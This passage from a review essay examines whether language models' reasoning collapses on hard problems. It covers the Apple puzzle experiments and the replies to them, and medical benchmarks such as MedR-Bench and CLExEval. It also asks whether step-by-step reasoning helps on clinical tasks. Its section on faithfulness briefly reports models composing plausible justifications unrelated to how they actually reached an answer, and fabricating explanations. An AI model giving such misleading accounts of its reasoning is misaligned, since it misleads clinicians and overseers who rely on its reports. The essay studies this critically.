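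## Does the reasoning break down, or only the final answer?

Most of the tests so far graded only the final answer. A model can reason mostly soundly and still answer wrongly, or pick the right option for a wrong reason, as the four open models did on the residency questions. Some researchers say that models' reasoning "collapses" on hard problems, but that claim comes from experiments with puzzles, and it is not obvious what it would mean for patients.

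### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

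Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size both scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. A three-seat boat can't get more than five pairs across under these rules, yet the team tested larger groups and counted every one as a failure. Tower of Hanoi solutions also get so long that, at about 10 tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for roughly 12 disks. When Lawsen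 asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, the models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

These objections explain part of the result. A list of 255 moves needs only about 2,550 tokens, however, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well below the limit. He suggests that they cut their answers short. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and the towers above 12 disks from their revised paper, but they report that the first illegal move at eight disks came at around move 40, which stopping early would not explain.

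In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still broke down at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat but struggled with five pairs and three seats, so the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty.

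### What would count as collapse

As with long clinical tasks, all-or-nothing scoring can produce a cliff by itself. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time but eight disks only 8% of the time. To see whether anything has broken, one has to work back from the success rate *P* on tasks of *n* steps to the accuracy per step:

$$s=P^{1/n}$$

If accuracy per move (*s*) stays level while the chance of solving the whole puzzle (*P*) falls, small errors are adding up. If *s* drops sharply at some size, "collapse" is a fair description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. If we take that as 97%, it got about 99.9% of moves right, and the same accuracy per move would have solved eight disks 77% of the time. It almost always failed at that size, so its accuracy per move must have fallen too. That looks like a real threshold, at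 least for a model from early 2025.

The medical equivalent would be a sharp fall in the accuracy of each judgement once a case passes some level of difficulty or length, after researchers had ruled out unanswerable questions and text too long to fit. This would be harder to measure than in puzzles, where software can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues doubt that such exact checking is possible in less structured fields. Medical researchers have mostly described other failures: reasoning with gaps, correct diagnoses that appear in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and diagnoses settled too early.

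### Correct steps with some missing

In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on MedR-Bench, which they built from 1,453 published case reports. A grading system based on GPT-4o split each model's reasoning into steps, set aside repetitive ones, and searched the web to check the rest. "Factuality" is the share of the checked steps that were correct. "Completeness" is the share of the steps in the original report's discussion that also appear in the model's reasoning.

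Nearly 90% of the reasoning steps were correct, while completeness was mostly between 70% and 80%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 98% on factuality and 83% on completeness when given all the test results. QwQ, a wordier model, scored 84% and 80%.

A missing step isn't always a fault, because case reports often include teaching explanations that a specialist would skip. Still, an omission is harder for a doctor to notice than a false statement, because there is nothing on the page to check.

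Missing information reduced accuracy more than bad reasoning about the information supplied. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 89.8% of cases correctly when it had every test result, 76.2% when it had to ask for tests over several rounds, and 71.8% when it could ask only once. In the longer exchanges, models often requested tests that they had already received or that the simulated patient had said were unavailable.

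The gap between reasoning and final answer is widest for treatment. For most models, more than 95% of the reasoning steps were correct, but no model's treatment plans matched the published ones in more than about 31% of cases. Some of the mismatches were probably acceptable alternatives, since a case report describes only what one team did.

### The right diagnosis in the reasoning but not in the answer

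In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for times when a model wrote down the right diagnosis and then gave a different one. Clinicians chose 40 rare and complex cases and prepared five versions of each. The first was the full case, and the second left out the name of the disease. The third also removed or blurred the strongest clue, and the fourth did the same to the two strongest. The fifth, the most abstract, removed or generalised details such as age, timing and disease-specific findings. This gave 200 instances for each of two models, GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B.

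The instructions required each model to write a reasoning section with three to five possible diagnoses, then a final response. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the output. When the final diagnosis was wrong, software searched the reasoning section for the correct one. It found the correct diagnosis in 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 failures (68.6%) and 44 of HuatuoGPT's 100 (44.0%).

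The team calls this a "reasoning-to-output mismatch" and concludes that GPT-4o-mini often had the answer without committing to it. But the model had to name several candidates, so a match may only mean that it considered the right disease and ranked another one higher, as doctors often do. If a mention anywhere in the reasoning had counted as correct, GPT-4o-mini's score would have risen from 57% to 86.5%. The Boston emergency-room study marked its lists of five in a similar way. Whether such an output counts as a failure of judgement or a good differential diagnosis depends on what the doctor wanted from it.

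The study gives a better reason to worry about model graders, which often passed outputs that its human experts had scored very low on at least one measure. The team gave the graders 142 such outputs along with the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of them, and HuatuoGPT passed all 138 it scored. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the poor differential reasoning. MedR-Bench used a larger model and checked facts online, so its grades may be better, but physicians still need to confirm its high factuality scores.

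### Settling on a diagnosis too early

People who claim that models settle on one answer too soon usually cite the 21-model study by Rao and colleagues. Its 29 vignettes came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and were presented in stages. At each stage, the model answered "select all that apply" questions, and a medical student marked its answers against the manual's key.

According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that the failure rate was "often" above 0.80. Yet overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and in the paper's regression, accuracy was only about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of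 the time, so their average accuracy on differentials must have been between 70% and 79%.

Both figures can be true because the failure rate gives no partial credit. One missing or extra diagnosis fails the whole question. If a question lists six diseases and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, it will get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶), a failure rate of 82%. The accuracy figures must have given partial credit to be consistent with the failure rates, but the main text doesn't explain how.

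Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their scores can't establish this, because a model fails whether it lists too many diseases or too few. Results from the later stages suggest otherwise. Each model's earlier answers stayed in view as the case went on, so a model that had fixed on a wrong disease could easily have stuck with it, but the final diagnoses were nearly always right. *CLExEval* has more direct evidence of premature collapse, though for only one model. Its experts gave HuatuoGPT 0.55 out of 1 for differential reasoning, against 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini, and noted that HuatuoGPT often fixed on a single wrong diagnosis.

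The vignette study also reports a combined score called PrIME-LLM, which runs from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The score is the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each kind of question. Because area grows with the square of length, a model that scored 0.88 on everything would get 0.88², or 0.77. Most of the apparent extra spread comes from this squaring, and PrIME-LLM ranks the models almost identically to plain accuracy (rank correlation 0.98), although the team says it reveals gaps that accuracy hides.

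Optional reasoning settings were off, so newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus may have scored higher with them on. No doctors answered the questions for comparison. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of an examination in prenatal diagnosis, included two doctors. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on clinical vignettes even the best model was up to 25 points behind the more senior doctor. A comparison with one doctor is limited evidence, but it suggests that these models find weighing a whole case harder than recalling facts.

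### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning improves accuracy on medical exam questions, but only up to a point. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 to reason about medical questions and varied how many tokens the models could write before answering. Accuracy rose with the limit until about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Forcing a model to continue by adding the word "Wait" helped little and sometimes made answers worse. When asked which artery stops a fused kidney from rising to its normal position, one model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, then switched to a wrong answer when made to think again. The team attributes such failures to missing or false medical knowledge, which more reasoning can't correct.

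Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, found the same general pattern with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on 15 sets of 200 questions. Reasoning improved small models by 15% to 20% and large ones by 5% to 10%. Most of the gain came within the first 256 tokens, with little after 512. The team fitted a logarithmic curve to the results, but its published coefficient would imply a gain of 44 points by 256 tokens, far more than they measured, so the curve is useful only for its general shape.

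On clinical text, by contrast, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models that Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They ran each model on the 87 tasks of the BRIDGE benchmark, once asking for the answer alone and once asking for reasoning first. The strongest models lost little (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 for GPT-4o), and weaker models lost more.

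The losses also grew with the length of the reasoning. The reasoning prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by about 5% on the items where it wrote least and by about 15% on those where it wrote most. Models write more about hard items, but the team compared both prompts on the same items, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the larger losses. This still isn't a controlled test of length, because the team didn't set how much the model wrote.

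The kind of task probably explains much of the conflict. Many of the BRIDGE tasks ask a model to extract or label something already in the text. These tasks require little reasoning, and a long chain of it can lead the model away from the wording. Some of the loss may come from scoring, since the question-answering and summary tasks are scored on overlap with a reference text. DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default, so for that model the experiment didn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

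Simple recall questions show how the extra text from step-by-step reasoning can hurt. In one example from *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a model asked for the longest cranial nerve began adding up the branches of the trigeminal nerve and chose it over the vagus, the correct answer. Among 200 questions where step-by-step reasoning had hurt, the reasoning was wordy in this way in about nine in ten. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions where reasoning had helped, since the reasoning there may have been just as wordy.

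Outside medicine, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in accuracy as reasoning gets longer. Much of the reasoning appears unnecessary. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trained Huang's 7B model to stop sooner when its confidence was high, which cut its average reasoning length from 2,451 tokens to 1,100 while its accuracy stayed competitive, at 58%. These are small or older models, and the best current ones may be most accurate at a different reasoning length.

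### Does the written reasoning show how the model got there?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the answer. A model can write a medically sound explanation that isn't faithful, for example if it recognised the exam question and then composed a justification. Wu and colleagues warn that such explanations can lead to too much trust, and Gu's team found that models fabricated plausible explanations.

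Researchers often grade reasoning that the model wrote for them to read. *CLExEval* told the models what headings to use. It also dropped GPT-5.1-chat after a pilot, because the model declined to give its step-by-step reasoning and offered a short explanation instead. DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning twice, once before the answer and once within it, and the MedR-Bench charts report scores for the second version. A doctor who reads only that version may miss a line of reasoning that the model tried and abandoned.

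The experiments by Bi and colleagues provide a partial test. They shortened or deleted the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 models had already written, then had the models answer. Accuracy fell, which shows that the written reasoning contributed to the answers. But it fell only modestly for large models, so they would have answered most questions correctly without any written reasoning. On those questions, the explanation may be medically correct but reveal little about what produced the answer. A stricter test would change one stated reason, such as a potassium level, and see whether the conclusion changed.

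Written reasoning is therefore useful to clinicians mainly for spotting wrong answers. A false statement in it is a good reason to distrust the answer, but an explanation without errors is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### A threshold or a slope

*CLExEval* is one of the few medical studies with enough levels to show the shape of a decline. Its failure counts imply these accuracies, each based on 40 cases:

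| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 95% | 77.5% |
| Disease name removed | 65% | 60% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed or blurred | 30% | 42.5% |
| Most abstract version | 32.5% | 22.5% |

HuatuoGPT's performance declines fairly steadily as information is removed from the cases, while GPT-4o-mini's drops in two steps. The full case could contain the name of the disease, so the first drop, which came when the answer was no longer in the text, isn't a failure of reasoning. It accounts for 30 points of the reported fall from 95.0% to 32.5%. The second drop, when the second clue is removed, looks more like a threshold. But the clinicians had removed the facts that support the diagnosis, and nobody tested how much worse doctors would do on the same versions.

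The other medical evidence in this section suggests a gradual decline. Accuracy levels off or falls gradually as reasoning gets longer, and the performance loss from step-by-step prompts on clinical text also grows gradually. The high failure rate on differential diagnoses comes from strict marking at a single level of difficulty, so it can't show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Performance fell steeply when agents handled 25 insurance cases in one session, but the decline could have been gradual or sudden because the team tested no intermediate batch sizes.
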